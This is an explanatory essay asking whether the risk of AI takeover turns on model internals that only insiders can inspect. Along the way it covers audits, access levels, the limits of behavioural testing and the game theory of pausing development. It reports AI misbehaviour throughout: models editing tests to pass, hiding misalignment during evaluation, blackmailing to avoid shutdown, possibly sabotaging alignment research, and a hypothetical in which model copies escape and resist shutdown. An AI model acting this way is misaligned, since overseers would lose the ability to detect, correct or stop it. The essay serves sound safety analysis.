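# Does the risk of AI takeover turn on technical facts that better public reasoning cannot supply?

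## What the dispute is about, and the steps from a misaligned model to a decision

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is misaligned when it pursues goals or acts in ways that its developers did not intend and would reject. Suppose a company asks a coding model to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the model edits the tests so that the broken program passes. The developers wanted working software, but their training rewarded passing tests. Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. This case is mild because anyone who opens the test file can see what happened. It would be worse if training accidentally gave the model an aim that affected its behaviour only in rare conditions.

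AI takeover is the outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes and nobody can take it back. This has never happened, so any example is hypothetical. In one such example, a company has handed most of its research, and the running of its data centres, to thousands of copies of one model. The copies share an aim that nobody intended. They behave well wherever people are checking, install themselves on computers the company does not control, and gather money and allies. By the time someone tries to shut them down, it is no longer possible.

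The usual argument linking misalignment to takeover is called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach if a system has more resources, continues to exist and faces no interference, so a sufficiently goal-directed system with the wrong goal will tend to resist correction. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, concentrate on this power-seeking failure because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. They also point out that safety measures may still keep a misaligned system under control.

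Much of the literature uses "loss of control", a broader term, where others say "takeover". Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control by how much harm follows and how hard it is to stop. Takeover falls in the strict category. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI systems disrupt a society so badly that nobody is in charge.

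### Who can see inside a model

A model's internals are its weights and activations. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. The activations are the numbers that the model computes with those weights, layer by layer, each time it processes an input. Researchers can train a small second program, called a probe, to read activations and estimate something about the model, such as whether its last reply was a lie. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe successive levels of access to a model, starting with the text of a reply, then the probabilities the model gave to each word, then the hidden layers one by one from the output inward.

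Training details are a separate matter, and include the data, the rewards, the graders that assigned them, and the amount of computation. In the coding example, a log might show that the grader gave full marks to hundreds of edited test files, which would explain the behaviour and suggest where else to look for it. This would be harder to see from the weights alone.

Another source of evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. It is in ordinary language, so people can read it without special tools, and a sentence such as "the simplest way is to change the test" is very plain evidence. But developers often withhold this text from outsiders, and it is imperfect evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, cites models that learned to obscure their plans to cheat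 on performance tests.

An examiner with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its internals. Grey-box access falls in between, but the term has no settled meaning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a partial view of the internals, such as word probabilities or some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a deployed system's logs and instructions but not to the underlying model. In the second paper's typical case, the model's owner has white-box access, a firm that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, and a regulator who arrives after an incident has black-box access and must ask the owner for anything more.

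Specialists hired to test a model before release often have access closer to a regulator's than to the owner's. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators are often restricted to black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought added, and get days for work that could use weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies have reasons to limit access, since it can expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary query access to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities into a rival model. Companies' reluctance can persist even after a serious accident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

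Open-weight models are an exception, since anyone can download the weights and study the activations, but their training data and reward records usually stay with the developer.

### The hope and the objection

"Societal reasoning" here means how the people and institutions that make decisions about AI form beliefs and weigh choices. They include company leaders, officials, legislators, journalists and voters. Improving societal reasoning means bringing their beliefs closer to the evidence. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) describes the goal as having important decisions made by people, or AI systems, whose beliefs are informed, unbiased and responsive to as much of the available evidence as is practical.

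Part of the plan is to build AI tools to improve public reasoning. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes several, including one that would extend a system already running on the social network X. Users of X can attach a correcting note to a misleading post, and everyone sees the note once a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots have begun to write these notes too, under the same human approval process. The proposed tool would add notes across the whole internet, using a classifier to predict which ones readers of different views will accept, so that the context arrives before a falsehood has spread. Forethought roughly estimates that this would cost one to ten US cents per tweet-length post.

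A second tool would track how reliable public figures are. It would collect a person's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, check each against primary sources or later events, and display the record. For AI, it could show which executives and critics had been right about earlier models.

Forecasting systems are a third kind. One AI system writes questions about what newspapers will report, a second assigns probabilities, and a third reads the newspapers and scores the answers. This provides a large, cheap supply of practice. The method works best for short-term forecasts. In a 2024 essay, Forethought expects that there will be no ground truth to train on for forecasts more than a year out, so developers would have to rely on human judgement of the reasoning.

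The hope is that very few powerful people want an AI takeover, so most of the risk comes from what Forethought calls "unforced errors", which decision-makers would avoid if they had accurate beliefs. The objection is that the decisive fact is whether a particular model is misaligned, and only a few specialists can examine the model's internals and training records, so better reasoning by everyone else cannot establish it.

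### The chain from fact to action

Both claims concern a sequence of events. For people to avert harm from a misaligned model because they found out about it, eight things have to be true.

1. A model is misaligned.
2. Evidence of the misalignment exists. The unintended aim has left a trace in the activations, in a training log, in a chain of thought or in something the model did. Some models can tell a test from real use, so the trace may be missing from exactly the places where evaluators look.
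3. Someone with access sees the evidence. Training a large model produces far more records than any team can read.
4. That person interprets it correctly. A strange passage of reasoning may reveal a hidden aim, or it may reveal a bug in the grader. Mistakes run both ways, towards missed dangers and towards false alarms.
5. Someone discloses it to the people who will decide. Inside a company this may take only a memo to the chief executive. Beyond the company it takes a published report, a filing with a regulator or a leak.
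6. Those people believe it. This is easier when the evidence is legible, meaning that decision-makers without specialist training can understand it and find it convincing.
7. They act together. A developer that withdraws its model while its competitors carry on with similar ones may have changed little, so the action may need an agreement among companies, a law or a treaty.
8. The action works, and in time. In the worst of the situations described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the mechanisms of control have failed and corrective measures no longer have any effect. The same document expects loss of control to emerge gradually more often than all at once, which would leave room for a warning to be useful.

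Steps 2 to 4 make up detection, which means obtaining evidence that shifts an informed person's belief about whether a given model is misaligned. Steps 7 and 8 are the response, and disclosure and belief connect the two. The first four steps usually happen inside the developer. Sometimes all eight do, as when a chief executive reads the memo and cancels the release without the public hearing about it. The chief executive's reasoning also counts as societal reasoning.

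A little arithmetic shows why the parties care so much about where the chain is weakest. Take a model that is in fact misaligned, and let p₂ be the probability that evidence exists, p₃ the probability that someone with access sees it given that it exists, and so on, each conditional on all the steps before it. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is then the product

p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈.

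A product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor. If steps 2 to 4 have a 5% chance of jointly succeeding, the overall chance of success is at most 5%, even if every later step goes perfectly. It is also at most 5% if detection is perfect but there is only a 5% chance that anyone listens and responds well. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that much of the disagreement is about which factors are small and which of those better reasoning could raise.

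The formula also makes two contested simplifications. It describes a single pass through the chain, but a law adopted because of one model can change who gets to examine the next one's internals. It also covers only action that waits for evidence about a particular model. People sometimes act on a general risk before they have such evidence, so the chain is not the only route to safety.

### Three ways to lack the facts

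The claim that the public lacks the technical facts about a model could be about expertise, access or the state of the science.

If a developer published everything it has on a suspect model, including activations and reward logs, a legislator who opened the files would lack the expertise to understand them. Better reasoning might still help her a good deal without turning her into an engineer. She needs to know which specialists have been right before, whether they have a stake in the answer, and whether specialists with opposite interests agree. Tools that track reliability or explain a technical report in plain words address these questions, but somebody competent still has to read the files.

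Now suppose the developer publishes nothing. A professor who has spent ten years building probes is then no better placed than the legislator, because both lack access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, combine lack of access with lack of expertise when they write that many safety-relevant details "are legitimately confidential and require expert interpretation", but the two problems need different remedies. No tool, however good, can infer a company's unpublished training log from public text. Reasoning can change access only by leading someone to a decision, as when a legislature requires developers to admit inspectors or a company concludes that secrecy is driving customers away. Brundage and colleagues propose to address the access problem with independent auditors, who would see confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on,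 much as accountants do for a company's books.

In the third case, the developer gives the best specialists access to every file, and they still cannot tell whether the model is misaligned because no one has a method for determining this. Some of today's difficulty comes from this lack of methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls alignment an open scientific problem. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits, of which only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

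Uuk and colleagues give the most systematic picture of the gap. They reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking. Three raters scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. No study scored high on the last criterion. Their overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious flaws; the phrase is not an estimate of probability. For situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances, the verdict ranged from "highly implausible" under conservative scoring to "weakly plausible" under generous scoring. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, so the review provides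 little direct evidence about the systems of late 2026. It also concerns what AI systems in general can and tend to do, which is an easier question than whether one particular model has a hidden aim.

Where the science is missing, neither a specialist with full access nor a voter has the fact, and reasoning cannot supply it to either. Reasoning can influence how much money goes to the missing research and how sensibly people choose while they wait for the results. The wait may be long for some properties. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible research cannot study the most dangerous ones under realistic conditions, since a fully realistic test of whether a model would escape its developer's control would have to give it a real chance to escape.

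## The objection that reasoning cannot replace access to the model

In 2024 Forethought put a rough size on the benefit of better beliefs. The essay's author wrote that his probability of AI takeover would more than halve if he thought people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. The objection is that people cannot reason their way to evidence they do not have. Nobody seems to have published it as a complete argument, though several researchers defend parts of it. Here is a reconstruction in its strongest form:

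1. Whether a model is misaligned depends on what it would do in every situation it might meet, including those nobody has observed.
2. An aligned model and a dangerously misaligned one can produce almost the same public evidence. They get similar test scores, behave equally well for customers and come with similar announcements from their developers.
3. If two possibilities would produce the same evidence, no amount of reasoning about that evidence can reveal which one is true.
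4. So better reasoning about public evidence leaves open whether the model is misaligned.
5. The evidence that could settle the matter is in the model's internals and training records, and only specialists with access can obtain and interpret it.
6. Preventing takeover depends mostly on finding out which models are misaligned.
7. So better reasoning by everyone else can do little to prevent takeover.

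The argument reaches a conclusion about knowledge (step 4) and another about risk (step 7). The second conclusion needs the extra claim that preventing a takeover depends on finding out which models are misaligned. None of the researchers below argues for that claim, and it is open to doubt because a law could require the same precautions for every powerful model.

### Models that look the same from outside

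The claim that good and bad models can look alike has the most support. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives a simple version of it. People use models for so many purposes that nobody can test them exhaustively, and a model may behave differently when it has memory, tools, a role to play or reason to believe someone is testing it.

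Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives the idea a mathematical form. Write θ for a complete description of how a model would behave in every possible situation. Evaluators only ever observe a finite set of interactions, and the model may pick up a cue that it is in a test, such as the style of the questions. Suppose two models, θ and θ′, act identically in every interaction the evaluators observe and differently in some others. Then every dataset D that the evaluation could produce is equally likely under both:

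P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D).

No rule for telling the two models apart from the data can do better than guessing.

Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a simulated agent that has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. One agent always avoids the lava. A second follows the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. Both pass every test, but in real use the guardrails are missing half the time. A third agent also passes; it does not take shortcuts to save steps, but it cannot find its way without the guardrails. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to show that this can happen outside a toy world. The model complied perfectly when the prompt openly marked an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

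The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions, one of which is that such pairs of models exist. It does not establish how often ordinary training produces them, which anyone assessing a real model needs to know. Santos-Grueiro still thinks behavioural tests are worth running, because they can find specific failures and establish limits on how a model behaves under similar conditions. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) similarly prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even unlimited questioning of a model cannot certify that it will stay aligned after its next update. They constructed their examples deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training produces them.

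These results apply to experts as much as to the public. A developer's safety team that only questions the model and reads its answers is no better placed than a journalist. But a company that published measurements of its model's activations would give the public a different kind of evidence. The results concern behavioural evidence, and the objection gets from them to a claim about the public by adding the premise that companies keep evidence from inside their models private.

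The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that white-box tools, unlike black-box methods, can reach knowledge that a model holds internally but does not express. FAR.AI also asks AI companies to be more open about how they currently detect deception, which suggests that even outside specialists do not know how well the companies are doing.

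### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 advanced models, 200 are misaligned. 98% of the aligned models and 90% of the misaligned ones pass a public test. Auditors with inside access have a better method, which flags 70% of the misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of the aligned ones. These figures are invented, and only audit experiments could supply real ones.

| Result | Misaligned models | Aligned models | Share misaligned |
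|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the public test | 180 | 784 | 19% |
| Fails the public test | 20 | 16 | 56% |
| Auditors flag it | 140 | 40 | 78% |
| Auditors do not flag it | 60 | 760 | 7% |

Before any test, the probability that a given model is misaligned is 20%. For someone who learns only that it passed the public test, Bayes' rule gives

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.98) = 0.18 / 0.964 ≈ 19%.

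The clean result has moved the figure by about one percentage point. A brilliant analyst with excellent AI tools would also arrive at 19%, because a pass contains nothing more to extract. An auditor who starts from the same 20% ends at about 78% after flagging the model and about 7% after clearing it. (If the model has already passed the public test, and the two results are otherwise unrelated, the audit leads to about 76% or 7%.)

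Better reasoning still helps a little in this example, because many people would otherwise take the pass as proof of safety. A failure is also strong public evidence, since it raises the probability of misalignment to 56%, but only 20 of the 200 misaligned models fail.

The example also shows that a public can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which models are misaligned. If it assigns a 19% chance of misalignment to every model that passed, it is calibrated, because 180 of those 964 models are misaligned. Forethought hoped for calibrated beliefs about takeover risk in general, and the objector can grant that the public might achieve this while denying that it would help anyone pick out the 180 misaligned models.

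How much the public can make up for a weak test by running many of them depends on whether the results are independent. If they were, passing ten such tests would lower the probability that a model is misaligned to about 10%, not far from the auditors' 7%. But independence is unlikely, because a misaligned model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. In the worst case, the same 180 models pass every time and the figure stays at 19%. Santos-Grueiro points out that collecting more data under the same conditions does not solve the problem. The strength of the objection therefore depends a good deal on how closely the failures of different tests are correlated, and outsiders can reduce that correlation by designing tests that differ in kind.

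### What processing a report can add

A general result in information theory, the data processing inequality, supports the claim that reasoning cannot go beyond its evidence. Let M be the fact of whether a model is misaligned, X a public report about it, and T anything that someone makes out of the report, such as a summary, a forecast or the verdict of an AI tool. The mutual information I(M; X) measures how much, on average, learning X reduces one's uncertainty about M. Then

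I(M; T) ≤ I(M; X).

Processing a public report cannot yield more information about the model than the report contains. This inequality holds as long as T depends on M only through X. If the tool has also read a leaked memo, X must include the memo.

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. In the worked example, a 20% probability that the model is misaligned corresponds to 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The public test result removes about 0.017 bits of this on average, and better reasoning cannot raise that figure. The audit result removes about 0.27 bits on average, roughly sixteen times as much.

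But this is only a ceiling, and people may be far below it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that the inequality assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is an encrypted message. Given infinite computation, anyone could recover the plain text, so in the standard theory the encrypted and plain versions contain exactly the same information about the sender's plans. For any real reader the encrypted version is useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define a quantity that counts only what a given class of observers, 𝒱, can use to make predictions. If t is the decryption procedure and Y is what the reader wants to predict, then

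I_𝒱(t(X) → Y) > I_𝒱(X → Y) ≈ 0.

Processing has created usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) takes a similar view. It calls the claim that deterministic transformations cannot increase information a "seeming paradox" and traces it partly to the assumption that observers have unlimited computational capacity.

Most legislators would struggle to understand a long technical report on a model. A tool that explained it correctly would give them usable information, even though it added nothing to the report. So would a tool that collected facts scattered across fifty reports that no one person had read together. How much such tools could add to public understanding depends on what developers publish. They could extract nothing more from a pass mark alone, but there may be a lot to extract from hundreds of pages of test transcripts. We can't tell from the inequality how much of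 that people already extract.

The inequality also assumes a fixed report, but a legislature that understood how little a pass mark reveals could demand an audit. This does not contradict the objection, which is about what outsiders can learn from the evidence they have. But step 4 is weaker than it looks, because the amount of public evidence can change.

Santos-Grueiro puts the same inequality to another use, and the result is more encouraging. A model can only treat tests and real use differently if it has some way of telling them apart. Let R be the setting (test or real use, each equally likely), Z what the model observes, and V the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action. He shows that

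V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)),

with the information measured using natural logarithms. Suppose the model's only cue is right 60% of the time. The formula then caps the difference at about 20 percentage points. A model that misbehaved whenever the cue pointed to real use would do so in 60% of real cases and also in 40% of tests, and the testers would soon notice. To hide well, a model needs a good cue. If evaluators could make tests nearly indistinguishable from real use, behaviour in tests would become much better evidence.

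The point about limited observers also applies to models. A prompt may contain signs of being a test that are too faint for a weak model to use but not for a stronger one. A test that is realistic enough for this year's models may therefore not be realistic enough for next year's.

### Two insiders on similar evidence

If access to a model settled whether it was dangerous, people with access should tend to agree. Two researchers at Anthropic have written about how they interpret the evidence there. Evan Hubinger (2025) adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from a document he had written for colleagues. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* replaced an earlier, gloomier internal memo that he admits "didn't age well". Both discuss models released up to the end of 2025.

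Hubinger's argument depends on a distinction between problems that are visible in a model's behaviour and problems that are not. Reward hacking is visible, and so is blackmail by models trying to avoid being shut down in invented scenarios. Developers can measure such behaviour and train it away, and he expects them to succeed. He thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". The misaligned ones found so far were easy to catch, because they wrote their bad reasons in their chains of thought and misbehaved openly in made-up situations.

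Hubinger is much more worried about a misaligned model that behaves well wherever people can check. His main route to such a model has four steps. First, companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on long tasks in the world, such as running a business, and these tasks reward gathering money and influence. Second, enough of this training produces a coherent agent with long-term goals. Third, most such agents would pretend to be aligned in order to keep their goals through training. Fourth, once a model is pretending, training that rewards good outcomes no longer corrects its goals, because its behaviour already gets the highest reward. At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of being a catastrophic problem, the highest of the three he considered. He still regards it as the most concerning, and says that developers have barely encountered it because they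 have done little training of this kind.

The last step of this route is very close to the claim that good and bad models can look alike, since good behaviour would then reveal almost nothing about goals. Hubinger hopes that researchers can look inside the model instead. He expects behaviour to become harder to oversee as models become more capable, but sees no equally basic reason why their internal processing should. A more capable model can pretend to be aligned more convincingly, but it is not clear that it can get better at not thinking about the pretence. In the discussion below his post, he acknowledges that models may develop concepts so alien that researchers cannot read them. Even if researchers could reliably detect misalignment, they might have no good way to fix it, because training against the detector could teach the model to evade it.

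Leike is more hopeful about much the same evidence. Early in 2025 he was nervous, because models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and deceiving people in evaluations. Later models did better on Anthropic's best overall measure, an automated audit in which one AI system tries to provoke the model into misbehaving in some scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored as a lot more aligned than the models of that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, scored better still. Simple additions to the training data reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to essentially zero.

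An outsider who saw only these falling scores could conclude either that the models had become more aligned or that they had become better at noticing tests. This is the situation the objection describes. Leike could go further because he had access. His colleagues used white-box methods to estimate how much awareness of being tested affected the results. They also found and removed a training dataset that was causing much of this awareness in Opus 4.5, and the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. He concludes that test awareness has some effect, but a minor one compared with the overall progress. Nobody outside the company could have run these checks, and Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models. This is the best concrete support in either essay for the claim that the decisive evidence is inside the companies.

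However, the check concerned models whose work people could still read and understand. Leike calls this "easy mode", and agrees with Hubinger that aligning systems far more capable than people is an unsolved problem. He is optimistic because he thinks developers need only build a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. That model can then work on the harder problem. Hubinger also supports this plan, but fears that a misaligned model would sabotage the research and align its successor to itself. A reader of Leike's essay adds that copies of one model, or of closely related models, will tend to make the same mistakes, so they may not catch each other's errors as separate groups of human scientists do.

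So the two men disagree less than their reputations as pessimist and optimist might suggest. They agree about the models they have examined and differ about how well present methods will work on models that nobody has built yet. More access to today's weights and training logs would not settle this, because the answer depends on how future training will generalise and how quickly capabilities will grow compared with the means of checking them.

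Some of the evidence on the second point is public. Hubinger argued in the discussion of his post that the gap between each model and the next keeps growing, which would make it harder to use a trusted model to supervise its successor. He relied partly on published measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Another participant, who had worked on a public index of AI capabilities, replied that the index was rising in a straight line and that the gap was roughly constant. Neither needed inside access to make these arguments, which bear directly on how worried to be.

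This weakens the objection, but less than a disagreement between two independent experts would. Hubinger and Leike work for the same company, which sells the models they are judging, and Leike commented on Hubinger's draft. Their agreement that current models are mostly fine is therefore closer to one expert's testimony than to two. When they disagree, an outsider can follow the arguments about future models fairly well, but has to take Leike's word for what happened when his colleagues removed the dataset.

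## The reply that experts detect and society responds

Someone who hopes for better societal reasoning can accept most of the objection. Perhaps only specialists with access to a model will ever find out whether it is misaligned, and clear thinking by senators and journalists cannot replace examining its activations. But the finding does not lower the risk by itself. The risk remains if a safety team discovers a hidden aim and the company releases the model anyway, or if the company withdraws it and a competitor releases a similar one a month later. On this view, experts handle detection, everyone who makes decisions about AI handles the response, and better reasoning is useful because the response is the step likely to fail.

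This reply disputes the objection's extra premise, that preventing takeover depends mostly on finding out which models are misaligned, but not its claim about knowledge.

### Unforced errors

Lukas Finnveden, who wrote the 2024 Forethought essay on "unforced errors", estimates that calibrated beliefs would more than halve the risk of AI takeover. He bases this on his view that many powerful people underestimate the chance of a takeover they do not want, so correcting the underestimate should lead them to prevent it.

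In a footnote, Finnveden adds another major source of risk, which accurate beliefs about takeover might not remove. Two states may race to build powerful AI because each thinks that losing to the other would be terrible. A government that scores winning the race at 100, losing it at 50 and an AI takeover at 0 would accept up to a 50% chance of takeover to turn a certain loss into a win, even with perfectly calibrated beliefs. Finnveden expects this kind of race between states rather than between companies in one country, because a state that saw a significant risk of takeover would stop its domestic race. He finds it less obvious how an international race would stop, but he is "decently optimistic" that it would if everyone involved put the probability of takeover at, say, 20% or more.

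So the estimate depends on a political judgement about what governments would do once they believed in the danger. It also takes the belief as given. If officials would reach 20% only after seeing evidence from inside the AI companies, then they can have accurate beliefs only if detection has gone well, and the experts deserve part of the credit for the lower risk. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* repeats the point about unforced errors and attributes them to a lack of "information or understanding". Better reasoning can improve understanding directly, but the objection is about missing information.

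### A society coherent enough not to destroy itself

Raymond Douglas makes a more ambitious case in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*. He argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people bring that about, it will be because they were not good enough at solving collective action problems, steering institutions and working out what is true. A society competent enough at these things could largely eliminate the risk of destroying itself. The same progress that makes AI dangerous may help, since it could also make people much better at coordinating. Douglas concludes that a massive increase in collective reasoning and coordination should be a core strategy, possibly with a higher priority than technical alignment. Taken far enough, he writes, it would let people avoid the alignment problem for as long as necessary, presumably because a society that could reliably agree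 not to build a dangerous system would not need to know how to make it safe.

He lists several difficulties himself. The threshold might be high, and the people whose use of the tools matters most might not adopt them, especially in international coordination and democratic oversight. Governments would need more power to prevent disasters, and unless the public also gained more power over governments, the result could be a stable dictatorship.

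One commenter on the post objects that Douglas leaves out the possibility that people might not understand something important in time. In the commenter's deliberately absurd example, the first AI able to prove that P ≠ NP, an open conjecture in computer science, would by default eat the Sun. A peaceful, honest and superbly coordinated society could still let a mathematician run the program because nobody had discovered the danger. This is close to the objection about model internals, applied to a whole civilisation. Douglas concedes that he is passing over a lot and that "epistemics" is a stretch as a name for everything he has in mind. His threshold may therefore include making the right discoveries in time. If it does, a society has to be good at technical detection to meet it, and coordination cannot replace that ability.

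Another commenter, Douglas, doubts that the tools would help much. Someone who had heard about the internet in 1980 might have expected it to transform coordination, but it made things both better and worse, and he expects the same of current language models by default. He sees some advantages over the internet, though. Few people hold power over AI, and he guesses that the average head of a leading AI company is somewhat worried about causing extinction, while the average head of a social media company may be fine with making something bad for the world. Informing a small number of people and helping them coordinate could therefore provide much of the benefit.

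### A game between two developers

Even well-informed people who all want to avoid takeover can fail to prevent it. Suppose two developers, A and B, have each built a model with the same suspected fault. Each can pause until researchers have fixed it, or continue. If there is no takeover, a developer scores 100 for finishing ahead of its rival, 80 for finishing level and 40 for finishing behind. A takeover scores 0 for both. Let r be the probability that one developer causes a takeover by continuing, and assume that the two risks are independent if both continue. A's expected scores are then:

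- both pause: 80
- A continues alone: 100(1 − r)
- A pauses alone: 40(1 − r)
- both continue: 80(1 − r)²

With r = 30%, the scores are as follows, with A's first in each pair.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 80, 80 | 28, 70 |
| **A continues** | 70, 28 | 39, 39 |

Both developers like the joint pause best. If A expects B to pause, A should pause too, because 80 beats 70. But if A expects B to continue, A does better by continuing, because 39 beats 28. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one good for both developers and one bad for both, and which of them occurs depends on what each expects of the other. If q is the probability that B pauses, A should pause when

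80q + 28(1 − q) ≥ 70q + 39(1 − q),

which works out at q of about 53% or more.

The scores are invented, but they illustrate how a technical finding can matter. If experts discover that a model is more dangerous than people thought, the developers will raise their estimate of r, which changes the game they are playing.

| Estimate of r | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival continues | Confidence in the rival needed to pause |
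|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Continue (90 against 80) | Continue (65 against 36) | No level is enough |
| 25% | Pause (80 against 75) | Continue (45 against 30) | 75% |
| 40% | Pause (80 against 60) | Continue (29 against 24) | 19% |
| 60% | Pause (80 against 40) | Pause (16 against 13) | None |

When the estimate is below 20%, each developer continues regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. Above 50%, each pauses regardless. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other enough to pause too, and the more dangerous they think the model is, the less trust they need. The 20% threshold matches the figure in Finnveden's footnote only because of the scores chosen here.

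Both developers can have the right estimate of r and still fail to pause. Suppose an auditor privately sends each of them the same convincing report, which puts r at 30%. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has read the report and believed it. A developer that had not would still think r was about 5%, and would certainly continue. So each gives the other at most a 50% chance of pausing, which is less than the 53% needed, and both continue. Both know the technical fact and would prefer a joint pause, but they lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. If the auditor presented the report to both of them in one room, and each saw the other accept it, they could pause. Finnveden similarly suspects that states that take deliberate risks to frighten each other could find a better way if it were common knowledge that this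 route led to a high probability of doom.

Promises to pause add little on their own. A developer that plans to continue scores 70 if its rival pauses and 39 if it doesn't, so it would make the same promise as an honest developer. In a pause on AI development, each side would therefore need to be able to check, among other things, whether the other is running large training runs or using the suspect model for internal research. Inspectors could check much of this from computing records and visits to data centres, without having to find out whether the model is misaligned.

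Experts with access are needed again to decide when the pause should end. If each of the two developers decides for itself whether its model is fixed, the pause lasts only until the more optimistic one is satisfied. An agreement would need to name someone both sides trust to judge this, and that person would need to see the models' internals.

Checks can make a pause hold even when r is too low for trust to be enough. When r = 10%, a developer that continues alone scores 90. Suppose its rival has probability d of catching it, and would then immediately resume as well, leaving both with 65. The cheat's expected score is 90 − 25d, which is less than the 80 it would get from an honest pause if d is above 40%. This assumes that the rival catches the cheat before it gains a lead, so slow checks would have to be more reliable.

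### What better reasoning cannot change in the game

Better reasoning can correct the developers' estimate of r and help them see that a joint pause is possible, but it can also undermine a pause. If two developers are pausing because they think r is 30%, and careful research shows that it is 10%, each now has a reason to resume development, so the more accurate estimate increases the risk. To maintain the pause, they would need inspections or penalties, which someone has to set up and pay for.

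The scores may also reflect values that no evidence will change. Douglas points out that some people would rather gamble on AI research bringing medical advances soon enough to save them or their families, even at a substantial risk of misalignment. In the game, such a person might subtract 15 points from a joint pause because of the delay. With r at 30%, the joint pause is then worth 65, less than the 70 from continuing alone, so this person can understand the model correctly and still prefer to continue.

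A state that thinks losing the race would be as bad as a takeover has a similar problem. If finishing behind scores 0 instead of 40, the state must be about 80% confident that its rival will pause, up from 53%. Such confidence is also harder to reach with more rivals. If a developer has nine rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all nine pause is only about 39%.

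### Dividing the work between citizens and experts

Only specialists can improve the game's estimate of r by studying the model, but they have no special authority over the scores of 100, 80, 40 and 0, which express how much people care about winning, losing and keeping control of the future. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2019) defends a general version of this division of labour for democracies, arguing that citizens should choose the aims of society and the trade-offs between them, and the rest of the state should work out how to achieve those aims.

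Christiano's reason is that modern societies depend on specialised knowledge. According to the summary of his view in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017), citizens would have to become experts in sociology, economics and political science to choose the means as well as the aims. He observes that people routinely rely on doctors and mechanics without understanding what they do, and still look after their own interests reasonably well. There is no comparable group that everyone recognises as experts on what a society should aim for.

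Citizens also need some assurance that experts are pursuing the aims citizens have chosen. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of epistemic labor in democracy*, describes four safeguards from Christiano's earlier work. The first is solidarity, which means that citizens rely on experts who share their political aims and outlook. The second is overlapping understanding, which means that many people know part of what an expert knows, so an economist can follow some of a climate scientist's reasoning and notice if it goes wrong. Third, experts from rival parties compete to find each other's errors. Fourth, experts who turn out to be incompetent or dishonest lose their influence or jobs.

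Prijić-Samaržija broadly supports this scheme but thinks it asks for too much deference. Citizens could end up obeying decisions they do not understand merely because a reliable process produced them. Even if the process is reliable, she argues, they are not justified in trusting it without some evidence that it is. This evidence could concern the experts' character, the reputation of their institutions, or whether the four safeguards are working, so citizens would not have to follow the technical arguments. Christiano raises a related worry about his own model. If people choose society's aims without any reasonable confidence that it is pursuing them, their control is incomplete, and the knowledge that would give them this confidence is unevenly spread.

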